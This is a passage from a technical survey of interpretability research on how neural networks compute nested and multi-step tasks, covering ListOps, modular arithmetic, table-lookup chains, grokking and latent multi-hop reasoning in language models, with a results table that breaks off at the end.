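Inside this network, Bai and colleagues found a tree of attention. Write the factors as digits *aᵢ* and *bⱼ*, counted from the right, and let *r* be the carry. The output digit *cₖ* then follows from

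*ĉₖ* = Σ *aᵢbⱼ* (over all *i* + *j* = *k*) + *rₖ₋₁*,

*cₖ* = *ĉₖ* mod 10, *rₖ* = ⌊*ĉₖ*/10⌋.

First-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at various positions. Second-layer heads collect the products needed for each output digit. Linear probes could read *ĉₖ* far more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The worked steps in training went row by row, as in 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, but the stored products are grouped by output column. So even the steps used to teach a network a task are not a safe gold tree for what it learns.

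### Parallel methods for sequential tasks

A network with 12 layers cannot compute a chain of 100 steps at one step per layer, but it may still get the answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks in which each input *σₜ* updates a state *q*, so that *qₜ* = δ(*qₜ₋₁*, *σₜ*). They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

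The simplest example is a light switch that starts off. A 1 flips it and a 0 leaves it alone. For the inputs 1 0 1 1, there are at least three ways to find the final state:

- Step by step, the switch is on, on, off, on.
- In pairs, 1 0 amounts to one flip and 1 1 to none, so together they make one flip and the switch ends on.
- By counting, there are three 1s, which is odd, so the switch ends on.

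Pairing halves the number of items each round, so 100 inputs take 7 rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any finite set of states, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. For many tasks, including the switch, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. They also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 such tasks with 100 inputs each. On every task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy.

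If the network has to report only the final state, a probe for the "off" state after the third input may find nothing, because neither pairing nor counting produces that state. Pairing produces descriptions of changes, such as "one flip", and counting produces the number 3, none of which appear in the step-by-step gold tree.

Calling such a method a "shortcut" is debatable. It skips steps of the gold tree, but it is right for every input and faster than the steps it replaces. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, call a method of the same kind the algorithm. Their networks decide which points in a diagram of points and lines are connected. Each layer triples the distance covered instead of following a path one line at a time, so *L* layers reach 3*ᴸ* lines. They contrast this method with the rule of thumb that two points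 are probably connected if both have many lines. The rule works on typical random graphs but fails on two separate clusters, each densely connected inside.

Liu and colleagues describe their shortcuts as valid computations, but the versions their networks learned were fragile. A network trained on sequences with about half 1s lost accuracy when the proportion changed or the sequences were longer. It had probably learned which counts are odd only for counts that appeared in training.

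It therefore helps to check separately whether a method departs from the gold tree and whether it is right on all inputs. A network that uses an exact parallel method solves the task correctly, so the test needs a second gold tree for that method. The task itself needs improving if a network can succeed with the rule about points with many lines, because that rule is wrong on some inputs.

### What the text gives away

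A probe can recover the nesting of a ListOps expression with a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The counter ignores the digits and doesn't distinguish MIN from MAX. Even an untrained transformer may provide something close to this count. If its attention weights are nearly even, each position receives the average of the value vectors so far, and a linear probe can estimate from that average how many opening and closing brackets have appeared.

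Layout, wording and variable names can also reveal parts of the tree. In a chain of lookups written in the order of application, a function's position gives its height, so the third function has height 3, and the chain's length gives its depth. The last token of a complete ListOps expression always closes the root. In deduction problems, given facts ("Erin is cold") are worded differently from rules ("cold people are rough"), so a probe can identify which statements can have height 0 by detecting sentence type alone. Variable names can reveal the order of calculation if a generator calls them *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂, which is why Lin and colleagues replaced them with random letters.

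A measure that Dziri and colleagues used for model shortcuts can also estimate how much such cues give away. Relative information gain is the share of the uncertainty about *Y* that disappears once *X* is known:

(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 if *X* settles *Y* and 0 if *X* is no help. For 7 × 49, the last digit of the answer follows from 7 × 9 = 63 alone, so the gain from the two last digits is 1, and models did learn to get that digit right without the rest. In a sum modulo 10 of random digits, knowing all but one of them gives a gain of 0.

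Let *Y* be a node's height and *X* its position in the text. The gain is 1 in a chain with a fixed order and 0 in a fully shuffled chain of fixed length. A researcher can calculate the gain for position, length, sentence type or bracket count from the generator's output before training any network or probe. Intermediate values are usually safer targets than heights, because whether an inner list evaluates to 4 or 6 can't be read from the layout.

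### Design rules and their conflicts

| Rule | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every node is needed | Skipping a branch that has no effect on the answer | Regrouping, such as a running total |
| Answers are balanced | Guessing the commonest answer, or guessing from a count such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle | Cues that involve several features at once |
| Test combinations are absent from training | Recall of whole problems | Combinations with the same effect as a familiar one |
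| Test problems are deeper than training problems | Recall of complete trees, and rules that fit only the training depths | Parallel methods that work at any depth |
| Symbols and tables are random | Facts known from earlier training, including two-step facts recalled in one step, and names that reveal the order | Combined tables learned during training |
| Some statements are irrelevant | Using every statement in the text, by the network or the probe | Irrelevant statements that look different from the rest |
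| Height is unrelated to length and position | Reading heights from the layout | Brackets and repeated names |

Some of these rules conflict. When Lin and colleagues always listed the equations in the order of calculation, their network solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99 per cent of those with six and nearly 90 per cent of those with seven. Patching showed that the network passed results from one step to the next. But in that order an equation's height in the tree is the same as its place in the list, so a probe can read the height from position alone. Shuffling the equations removed this cue, but accuracy on five-step problems fell to around 40 per cent as the network turned to chaining numbers. For a network trained on ordered equations, it makes more sense to probe for the values of the variables than for their heights.

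A generator can separate length from depth by padding short chains with steps that do nothing, but this causes a similar conflict. Pruthi and colleagues found that such padding raised accuracy on held-out sequences of one-to-one tables from zero to almost perfect, because many padded sequences differ only in the position of those steps. Irrelevant statements outside the chain lengthen the text without creating these duplicates, provided they look like the relevant ones.

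A network can also fail on held-out combinations or greater depth for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when functions appeared in different positions at test than in training, even for networks that wrote out every step. Each operation should therefore occur in every position during training. Ye and colleagues found that networks relied on the rule of thumb when training included too many graphs with distances beyond their reach, which is nine lines for two layers. Removing those graphs led an ordinary two-layer transformer to generalise to long chains it had previously failed on. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network with a reach of three lines failed at that distance when trained only on distances of up to two. Success on deeper problems is therefore good evidence of a general method, but failure may mean only that the network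 has too few layers or was trained only on distances shorter than its reach.

### What no design can exclude

A solvable problem must contain the information that determines its tree, except for any tables the network has learned. A powerful enough probe can therefore compute the tree from the text. Shuffling and random names mean the probe must be more powerful, but they do not make the tree unreadable, so a baseline from an untrained network is still necessary.

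A set of problems also cannot distinguish two methods that give the same answer to all of them. Stepping through the switch's states gives the same answer as combining its inputs in pairs on every sequence, so telling these methods apart requires evidence from inside the network.

Recall cannot be eliminated entirely, because every calculation relies on basic steps that the network has memorized, such as 7 × 9 = 63. Held-out combinations and greater depth limit the size of memorized pieces, but a network may still recall the result of a small nested list and compute only the levels above it. If it does this for common lists but not rare ones, the gold tree describes its method on only some problems.

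## Nested arithmetic and ListOps

Nangia and Bowman built ListOps to test whether latent tree models can learn to find good parse trees. These networks produce their own tree for each sentence and are trained only on some other task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the latent tree models RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel scored 83.3 and 84.6 per cent, against 80.9 for a network that used trees from a conventional parser. Yet their trees matched no recognisable grammar and changed from one training run to the next. Either the networks could not find good trees or the task did not require them. ListOps is meant to require a correct parse, so failure on it would suggest that the networks could not find good trees.

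### Generating the problems

A short Python script generates the problems. It draws an operator at random and adds arguments, each either a digit or, with a fixed probability, another list of the same kind. Prefix notation puts the operator before its arguments, so a closing bracket has to mark the end of each list. The published dataset has 90,000 training problems and 10,000 test problems, each with a single-digit answer. The binary reference trees have an average depth of 9.6.

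MAX, MIN, MED and SM are deliberately easy. A network can compute each of them in one pass over a list while storing very little, such as the largest digit so far, so a network that fails has probably not identified which digits belong to which operator. Nangia and Bowman chose the operators and depths by experiment to maximize the performance gap between a TreeLSTM, which combines items in the order of a tree it receives, and an LSTM, which reads the symbols from left to right. Multiplication gave a smaller gap than the easy operators, and deeper nesting gave a larger one. They attribute the gap to memory, because halfway through an expression an LSTM has to hold an unfinished result for every open list, while a TreeLSTM processes one list at a time.

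### Networks that choose their own trees

With hidden states of 128 numbers, the TreeLSTM solved 98.7 per cent of the test problems using the gold trees, and the LSTM, which used no trees, solved 73.3 per cent. The latent tree models, which had to discover trees themselves, did worse than the LSTM. RL-SPINN solved 64.8 per cent and ST-Gumbel solved 61.0 per cent. An LSTM with hidden states eight times as long solved only 74.4 per cent. Eleven times as much training data helped the LSTM more than it helped the latent tree models.

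The trees themselves matched the gold trees poorly. RL-SPINN's best run had a parse F1 of 71.1, but its average over four runs was 39.8, slightly below the 41.6 for trees that always branch left. Different runs of the same model agreed with one another about as well as random trees do. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the networks never converged on one way of parsing, which would also have kept them from learning the operators properly.

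This is good evidence about two training methods, but it does not show that latent tree models in general cannot parse. By 2019 another latent tree model had reached 99.2 per cent, according to a comparison by Shen and colleagues. The LSTM's score is also a reason for caution about the task, because a model that gets nearly three quarters of the answers right may be parsing imperfectly or may be helped by the many nested lists under MAX and MIN that do not affect the answer.

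Shen and colleagues' network, Ordered Memory, is the stack reader described earlier. For ListOps, its memory has 21 slots for partial results. When a token arrives, attention over the slots picks the partial result the token attaches to. The network then stores that result in place of the pieces that went into it and leaves the other slots unchanged. Whenever the update was uncertain, earlier neural stacks mixed the "before" and "after" versions of the whole stack, which blurred every entry.

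Shen and colleagues extract trees from Ordered Memory without a probe. They find the memory slot with the highest attention weight at each token, use the shift in its position from one token to the next to count merges, and rebuild the tree from those merges with a standard parsing procedure. Over three runs, Ordered Memory solved 99.97 per cent of the ListOps problems, and its trees matched the gold trees with an F1 of 100. An ordinary transformer solved 57.4 per cent of the problems.

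That match is stronger evidence than a probe's would be, because the attention weights that yield the tree also control which results the network combines. High accuracy did not guarantee the match, since some inner lists can be flattened and the same architecture learned other valid groupings on the logic task. One likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that the ListOps reference tree adds items one by one from the left, which suits a network that reads in that direction. The F1 measures only the grouping. When Shen and colleagues replaced the function that combines two partial results with a simpler one, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent, so the network needs a good way to compute each step as well as a good stack.

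### The Neural Data Router

Ordered Memory has a parser's stack built in. Csordás and colleagues designed the Neural Data Router, a transformer, to follow a computation tree without a stack. All its layers share the same weights, so every operation is available at every step, and it has at least as many layers as the tree has levels. A *copy gate* keeps a token's hidden state unchanged until the token's inputs are ready, and *geometric attention* favours the nearest match.

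The copy gate works as follows. At each layer, a token has an old state *h*, and attention and a feedforward network propose a new state *u*. A second feedforward network produces a gate *g*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the token's next state is

*g* × *u* + (1 − *g*) × *h*.

When *g* is 0, the token passes through the layer unchanged. Because *g* depends on the output of attention, whether a token changes can depend on the other tokens. Training starts with the gates almost closed, at about 0.05, so a layer barely changes a token unless the network learns to open the gate.

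In geometric attention, each position *j* gets a separate probability *Pᵢⱼ* of being the match that position *i* is looking for. The attention weight is then

*Aᵢⱼ* = *Pᵢⱼ* × Π (1 − *Pᵢₖ*), over all positions *k* that are nearer to *i* than *j* is.

If two tokens both match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Softmax would give them equal weights. Another learned term lets a token attend only to its left or only to its right.

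#### Making depth count

The original ListOps generator does not strictly control depth, and the answer to a deep tree may depend on only a shallow part of it. Csordás and colleagues therefore generated their own version and sorted the problems by what they call dependency depth, which is the depth of the tree after removing every branch that no operator selected. MIN and MAX each select one argument, MED selects one or two, and SM uses all of them. `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` has dependency depth 1 because MAX selects the 9. Replacing MAX with SM raises the dependency depth to 2, since SM also uses the result of MIN.

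Under this rule, some problems require more work than their label indicates. In `[MAX 2 5 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` the dependency depth is again 1, yet a network that is always right must at least establish that the inner list does not exceed 5. The rule also requires only one path of depth 8 for a problem to be labeled depth 8, so the problem's other branches may still be irrelevant.

Training problems went up to depth 5 and test problems had depths 7 and 8, all within 50 tokens, so the deeper problems could not be much longer. The arithmetic task used addition and multiplication modulo 10, with the same depths and token limit. For example, `((4*7)+2)` is 0. In the table-lookup task, the network applies a chain of random one-to-one functions to one of eight symbols. In the forward version, `101 d a b` means applying *d* to 101, then *a*, then *b*. The backward version lists the same items in reverse.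 Training chains had up to five functions, and test chains had nine or ten.

| Network | ListOps | Arithmetic | Lookup, forward | Lookup, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 71 | 74 | 100 | 22 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 57 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 74 | 47 | 13 | 12 |
| Transformer with relative positions | 79 | 77 | 23 | 13 |
| Transformer with copy gate, relative and absolute positions | 90 | 80 | 98 | 98 |
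| Neural Data Router | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers on the deeper or longer test problems. Every network in the table scored at least 98 per cent on new ListOps and arithmetic problems no deeper than the training problems, so a test without deeper problems would barely have distinguished them. On lookups, the LSTM succeeds when the text lists the functions in the order they are applied and fails when the text lists them in reverse.

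The comparison is not entirely fair to the plain transformers. On ListOps, the Router had 20 layers in training and 24 at test, while the plain transformers had only 6. Csordás and colleagues could not get plain transformers as large as the Router to learn even the shallow problems, so the gate may help partly by making deep networks trainable.

The number of layers also matters on its own. Csordás and colleagues expected ten lookups to need about 12 layers, one for each function and a couple more for communication and output. In the backward task, accuracy on long chains was 99 per cent with 12 layers, 62 per cent with 10 and 24 per cent with 8, although all three networks solved the short chains perfectly. A 4-layer network got 96 per cent of the short forward chains right, including chains of five functions, so it must have merged some lookups into a single layer. A probe of that network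 could fail to find some of the intermediate values in the gold tree because the network never computed them separately.

#### What the attention maps show

Csordás and colleagues examined the Router's attention maps for one expression to see how it solves ListOps. The expression's most deeply nested part is `[MIN 1 7 4 [MAX 2 4 0 8 9 ] ]`. An outer MED takes the median of the value of this MIN list and 7, and an SM at the root adds that median to 5, 0, 7 and the value of a second MED list, `[MED 8 5 8 ]`.

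One of the 16 heads links arguments to their operators. At the first step, it links complete sets of arguments to MAX and the second MED, whose lists contain only digits. It links only 1, 7 and 4 to MIN, because the fourth argument has not been computed yet. Over the next two steps, other heads copy 9 to MAX and 8 to the second MED. The first head then starts linking MAX to MIN as an argument. Later, the value 1 reaches MIN, and two heads bring 1 and 7 together at the outer MED. The gates open in the same order, from the innermost lists outwards. Each operation takes two steps, one to gather the arguments and one to write the result.

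In this example, MIN selects the digit 1, so the MAX list has no effect on the answer, and by the dependency-depth rule the expression has depth 3 instead of 4. The network seems to have evaluated the MAX list anyway, but with a shortcut. Csordás and colleagues note that any MAX list containing a 9 evaluates to 9, so a head can copy the 9 without comparing the digits.

This evidence still comes from inspecting selected heads by eye on one expression, without testing what happens if a head is removed. The architecture was also designed to behave this way. Csordás and colleagues found parts of the same pattern in the plain transformer with relative positions, which suggests that tree-like attention can develop without the special components. On table lookup, that transformer's attention soon became blurred, and it failed on longer chains.

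### Order of operations in a language model

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) studied a pretrained model, Llama 3.2-3B, whereas the networks discussed so far learned one task from scratch. The prompts were expressions with three numbers and two operators, one of them + or − and the other × or ÷. Some expressions had brackets. In `2 + 3 * 3`, the gold tree has the intermediate value 9 and the answer 11. The model answered 4,401 of the 8,547 prompts correctly, and the analysis of intermediate values used only those.

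The main tool was the logit lens. A language model turns its last hidden state into a prediction by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to arithmetic under the name "early decoding", using it twice in every layer, after attention and after the feedforward network. Unlike a probe, the logit lens is not trained, so it cannot learn to do the arithmetic itself. But it will miss a value that the model stores in a different form from its output.

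In 2,799 of the 4,401 cases, or 63.6 per cent, the intermediate value was the top token at some point between layers 16 and 27. It always became the top token after a feedforward network, never directly after attention. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set attention's output in the first layer to zero, the model got 95.7 per cent of the answers wrong, while removing attention from a layer after the nineteenth had little effect. These results are consistent with attention bringing the numbers together and feedforward networks doing the calculation. In the remaining 36 per cent of cases, the model may have skipped the intermediate value or kept it in a form that the lens cannot decode. It would also help to know how often the top token is the result of the wrong grouping, which is 5 in this example.

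Linear probes could predict the intermediate value well much earlier, from just after the first layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe could do much of the arithmetic itself if the hidden state merely held the digits as numbers. For two independent digits from 1 to 9, the best linear formula in the digits accounts for all of the variance in their sum and 88 per cent of the variance in their product.

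Another probe used the state at each operator to predict whether that operation comes first or second. After attention in the first layer, it was right every time. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes precedence there, but the text before an operator contains simple cues to the order. For example, a + after an opening bracket comes first, and a + after a lone number comes second, since the other operator is always × or ÷.

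A perfect score is a little suspicious. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so its state at an operator cannot reflect what follows. The expressions `2 * 3 + 4` and `2 * (3 + 4)` are identical up to and including the `*`, but the multiplication is done first in one and second in the other. No probe can distinguish them at that point unless the tokenizer joins the operator to the bracket, which would reveal the order. The probe's test set can therefore have contained only a few such pairs, if any.

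Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states. In `3 + 4 * 5`, they swapped individual entries between the hidden states of `+` and `*`, ranked the entries by how much each swap favoured 35, the answer when working from left to right, and then swapped the most effective ones together. In several cases, the model then predicted the left-to-right answer. Simply turning each operator into the other would instead give 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. Because they selected the entries for this effect, the result shows that early operator states can alter the order of operations, but not that those particular entries normally encode it.

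### Filling in the tree in any order

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, usually beginning with the one it is most confident about. In *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), Kim and No compared that order with the order of the computation tree. Their ListOps models had to predict the value of every operation, not only the final one. For

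`SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2,5),7), MIN(3,8))`

the full answer is 2730: the left MIN is 2, MAX is 7, the right MIN is 3, and the sum modulo 10 is 0.

Kim and No trained an eight-layer model on 200,000 expressions of depths 1 to 5, then had the same model fill in its answers in two different orders. The first order was set by the model's confidence. In the second, the model completed all operations of height 1, then those of height 2, and so on (Kim and No call height "layer"), which guarantees that a parent's children are filled in before the parent. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

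The filling order made almost no difference. At depth 5, the model got 99.6 per cent right either way. At depth 6, beyond its training, it got 33.0 per cent right either way, and at depth 7 no more than 2 per cent. So missing children did not cause its failures on deeper trees. But the equal scores do not show that the model's own order followed the tree. It may have filled in children first, or it may have computed a parent's value internally before writing its children. A record of the filling order and a probe for the unwritten values could together distinguish these cases.

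Kim and No did keep such a record for the addition of 32-digit numbers. When the digits in a column add up to 9, the column passes on any carry from its right, so a run of such columns can make one digit of the answer depend on a column far away. A small model with standard training solved every tested case when it filled in digits from right to left. When it filled them in by order of confidence, it solved 99.2 per cent of the sums with runs of at least 28 columns. A second training method, PUMA, uses partial answers filled in by order of confidence. With that training, the model filling in digits by confidence solved 99.9 per cent of ordinary sums but 90.8 per cent of those with long runs. In 751 cases it wrote the digit at the end of a run before any digit inside the run, and each time it guessed the carry from that digit's own column. The guess was right 441 times and wrong 310 times.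 Ordinary sums would probably not have exposed this shortcut, because they rarely contain long runs.

In a further test on addition, Kim and No fitted a linear probe to the final hidden states to recognise positions whose incoming carry was already determined, then used it to choose which digit the model would fill in next. Out of 180 sums, the PUMA model's score rose from 141 to 180, and that of LLaDA-8B, a large pretrained diffusion model, rose from 165 to 179. The score fell from 175 to 167 for the model with standard training, and from 74 to 43 for one trained to put extra weight on easy tokens. Reading dependencies from hidden states can therefore improve a model's answers, but whether it does depends on the model, even when the task and its gold dependencies stay the same.

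### Exact labels and visible brackets

Nested expressions provide exact labels at any depth. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested ListOps up to depth 30, where problems had as many as 41,389 tokens. Their network applies a single layer repeatedly and has only 4,416 trainable parameters for ListOps. After training on depths 1 and 2, it solved all 2,800 test problems from depths 3 to 30.

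The network keeps a running count of open brackets, evaluates the lists where the count is highest, and repeats until no brackets remain. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it counts brackets and does not infer structure. They built the counting mechanism into the architecture, so the result does not show that ordinary transformers work this way. The accuracy of more conventional transformers that also reuse a layer fell from at least 97 per cent at depth 2 to between 37 and 43 per cent at depth 3, and to about chance at depth 10. Nangia and Bowman made parsing the only hard part of ListOps, but Ito and colleagues' result shows that counting brackets is enough to do it, because the brackets in the text already mark the parse.

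The easy operators create the opposite problem, since the gold tree may include values the network does not need to compute. Even Csordás and colleagues' rule leaves irrelevant branches beside the one deep path, and if a probe finds no value for such a branch, the network may not have computed one. Scoring nodes that affect the answer separately from nodes that do not would show whether the probe fails mostly on the irrelevant ones.

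Exact labels for values also do not determine when a network should compute them. In `[SM [MIN 4 7 ] [MAX 1 [MED 2 3 5 ] ] ]`, MIN and MED both have height 1. The Neural Data Router appears to start on all lists of height 1 at once. Ito and colleagues' network evaluates the most deeply nested list first, so it computes MED in the first round and both MIN and MAX in the second. Both networks follow the same gold tree, but a probe for all height-1 values after the first round would find only the value of MED in Ito and colleagues' network.

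## Chains of lookups

A chain of table lookups has no brackets to count, and with suitable tables every intermediate value affects the answer. *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018) introduced the task to test whether a network can learn skills separately and then combine them. An individual lookup requires only memory, so a network that gets individual lookups right but fails on chains must be failing to combine the lookups.

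Each table assigns an output to each of the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111. The generator draws eight tables at random and names them *a* to *h*. Any table can follow any table, including itself, which gives 64 two-step compositions. These are three rows from two of the tables:

| Input | Output of *g* | Output of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 100 |
| 001 | 110 | 000 |
| 010 | 001 | 101 |

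Table *g* maps 000 to 010, and table *c* maps 010 to 101, so applying *g* and then *c* to 000 gives 101. The gold tree is a line, with 000 at height 0, 010 at height 1 and the answer 101 at height 2. The network has to write both results, as 010101, though Liška and colleagues found much the same when they asked only for the answer.

### Why the tables are one-to-one

In the original task, no two inputs to a table share an output. There are 8! = 40,320 such tables. If a network gets 110 from *g* instead of 010, *c* always gives a wrong answer, so the network needs every intermediate value. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), which borrowed the task, also uses one-to-one tables.

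Suppose the generator instead drew each output independently. A given string would then be missing from a table's outputs with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34 per cent, so the average number of different outputs would be

8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸) ≈ 5.25.

After a second table of this kind, about 4.0 of the eight strings would remain. Two different values have a 1 in 8 chance of merging at each new table, so if ten more tables follow a mistake, the answer is still right with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74 per cent. A network could therefore lose track of the early steps in a long chain and still usually answer correctly.

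One-to-one tables do have a weakness. Liška and colleagues withheld two of the eight inputs to each composition for testing. A composition of one-to-one tables is itself one-to-one, so a network that had memorised the other six outputs could guess between the two unused strings and be right half the time without composing anything.

### Few networks learned to compose

Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 small recurrent networks, first on single tables and then on a mix of single tables and compositions. Most mastered the training examples. On the withheld inputs they averaged 19.6 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for networks trained with meaningless table names in the compositions. About 2 per cent of the networks scored above 80 per cent, far more than elimination could achieve, and 0.75 per cent scored above 90.

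The order of the training examples, rather than luck in the starting weights, seems to explain the successes. When the team retrained one of the best networks 1,000 times from its original starting weights, the scores varied about as widely as those from retraining one of the worst.

Even the successful networks may have treated `gc` as one indivisible name rather than as "*g*, then *c*". Networks trained on some of the compositions did poorly on the rest, and Liška and colleagues suspect that they treated each pair of letters this way. Such a network could still have inferred from six examples which two tables the name stood for.

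The network had the capacity to solve the task but failed to learn how. In another experiment, the team trained a network's hidden layer directly to keep track of the current table, the next table, the current string and the position in the output. That network then learned the contents of the tables from single lookups alone, and got 96 per cent of all single and composed problems right.

### Training attention on the known chain

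*Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) supervised attention instead of the hidden layer. The networks had one recurrent part that read the problem and another that attended to the input as it wrote each result. For the input `001 t2 t1`, the output was `001 000 011`. The network was trained to attend to `001` while copying it, to `t2` while writing `000`, and to `t1` while writing `011`.

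The training objective included a penalty for looking elsewhere:

(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵢ −*aᵢₜ* log *âᵢₜ*,

where *T* is the number of output steps, *âᵢₜ* is the network's attention weight on input token *i* at step *t*, and *aᵢₜ* is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. An attention weight of 1 on the correct token costs nothing, and a weight of 0.5 costs 0.69.

Hupkes and colleagues kept the test with held-out inputs and added two harder ones:

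| Test | What the training data lack |
|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Two of the eight inputs to each composition |
| Held-out compositions | Eight of the 64 pairs of tables |
| Held-out tables | Any composition with `t7` or `t8`, which appear only as single lookups |

Unguided networks of every size averaged at most 30 per cent on the held-out data, although all were nearly perfect on the training data. Guided networks were almost perfect on held-out inputs and did well on held-out compositions. They did slightly worse on held-out tables, where some runs fell short of a perfect score. Forcing attention to concentrate on a few tokens, without specifying which, did not produce similar gains.

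Guided networks did not learn a general procedure, however. On longer chains their attention blurred and accuracy dropped quickly. When the team supplied the correct attention weights from outside, the networks were almost always perfect even on very long chains, so they could do the lookups but could not work out where to attend. (The Neural Data Router, by contrast, did generalise to longer chains.)

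Guided networks are trained to make their attention match the gold chain, so the match is not a finding about how networks reason. These networks are still useful for checking a probe, because a probe that cannot find the chain in them is unlikely to find one elsewhere.

### Facts as lookup tables

A relation such as "wife of" is also a lookup table, with people as inputs and outputs. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a network can look up Barack's wife, Michelle, and then her year of birth, 1964. Michelle is the intermediate value. Here the network stores the tables in its weights and gives the answer without writing down the intermediate value.

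Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied such chains with invented facts. They made up 2,000 entities and gave each 20 relations to random other entities, making 40,000 one-step facts. The relations are not one-to-one, but with 2,000 possible outputs, a wrong intermediate value would rarely lead to the right answer. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the one-step facts and on many two-step facts derived from 95 per cent of them. The training data included no two-step facts that used any of the other 5 per cent.

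The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new two-step combinations had reached at most 9.2 per cent. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the reserved facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. The training data had 7.2 two-step facts for every one-step fact used to build them, so memorising everything means storing more than 313,000 facts. Composing the two-step facts instead requires at most two copies of the one-step facts, or 80,000 facts. Training penalises large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7 per cent at a ratio of 18 before the network had finished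 fitting its training data, while adding data without changing the ratio made no difference.

The network needs a second copy of the fact in its upper layers because information only moves upwards through the layers. The team traced the trained network's method with the logit lens and a form of patching. The lower five layers look up the first fact and hold the intermediate value at the position of the first relation, and the upper three look up the second fact. A fact that never served as a second step in training has no copy in the upper layers, so the network cannot use it as one.

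The same experiment shows that a probe can read a value that the network barely uses. When grokking began, the intermediate value was already readable at layer 5, but patching showed that it had very little effect on the answer. The network was still recalling most answers whole. The training format probably explains why the value was there. The network reads from left to right, so its state after "Barack's wife" is the same whether or not more words follow, and it had also learned to answer that shorter question with "Michelle".

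### The missing second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the network eventually improved on chains in which only the first fact had not been composed with others during training, but never on chains in which the second fact was new in this way. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that the second step generalises only after training on particular compositions.

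Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the network represents an intermediate value in the same way wherever it comes from. They replaced the state holding the value with the state for the same entity reached from a different fact, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The swaps succeeded more often as training progressed and accuracy on new combinations rose. For one-step questions, a linear formula could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers had only learned to pass along a finished answer.

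If upper layers fail because they lack the facts, using the same layers twice should help. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) applied a block of four layers repeatedly in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. With one pass, the network failed on the reserved facts. With two or more, it learned to combine them, but only long after it had mastered new combinations of the other facts. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes, still failed. Its hidden states contained the correct intermediate value, so a probe for that value could succeed on questions the network got wrong.

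Looping does not always solve the problem. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), the intermediate value was often readable after the first pass, but in a form that the next pass could not use well. Replacing it with the network's standard input vector for the same entity almost closed the gap between familiar and reserved facts, without retraining.

A model may also succeed on reserved facts without using a two-step method. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a small change to the training data that lets ordinary transformers combine such facts, and concludes that they tend to do it through a shortcut instead of step by step.

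### Hidden recall in large language models

A language model tested on real facts may have learned the link between the start of a chain and its answer directly. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for each step inside the model. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose intermediate value is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether describing him as the singer of "Superstition" strengthened the model's internal recall of him, and whether stronger recall increased its use of stored facts about his mother. For some types of relation, more than 80 per cent of prompts showed both effects. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better only on the first step.

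If a test uses real facts, a model may answer from a memorised link without combining them. Invented facts rule this out, but models handle them differently from real ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A test that uses only invented facts can therefore miss an ability that a model has.

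Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used real facts but filtered out likely shortcuts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The intermediate value is 86 and the answer is radon. Greenblatt's filters work as follows:

- The facts in a chain are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen the start and the answer together.
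- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the commonest one scores below 5 per cent. The same applies to intermediate values.
- No step is so familiar that the description works as a name. "The 17th US president" is excluded because a model can treat it as another way of writing "Andrew Johnson".

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
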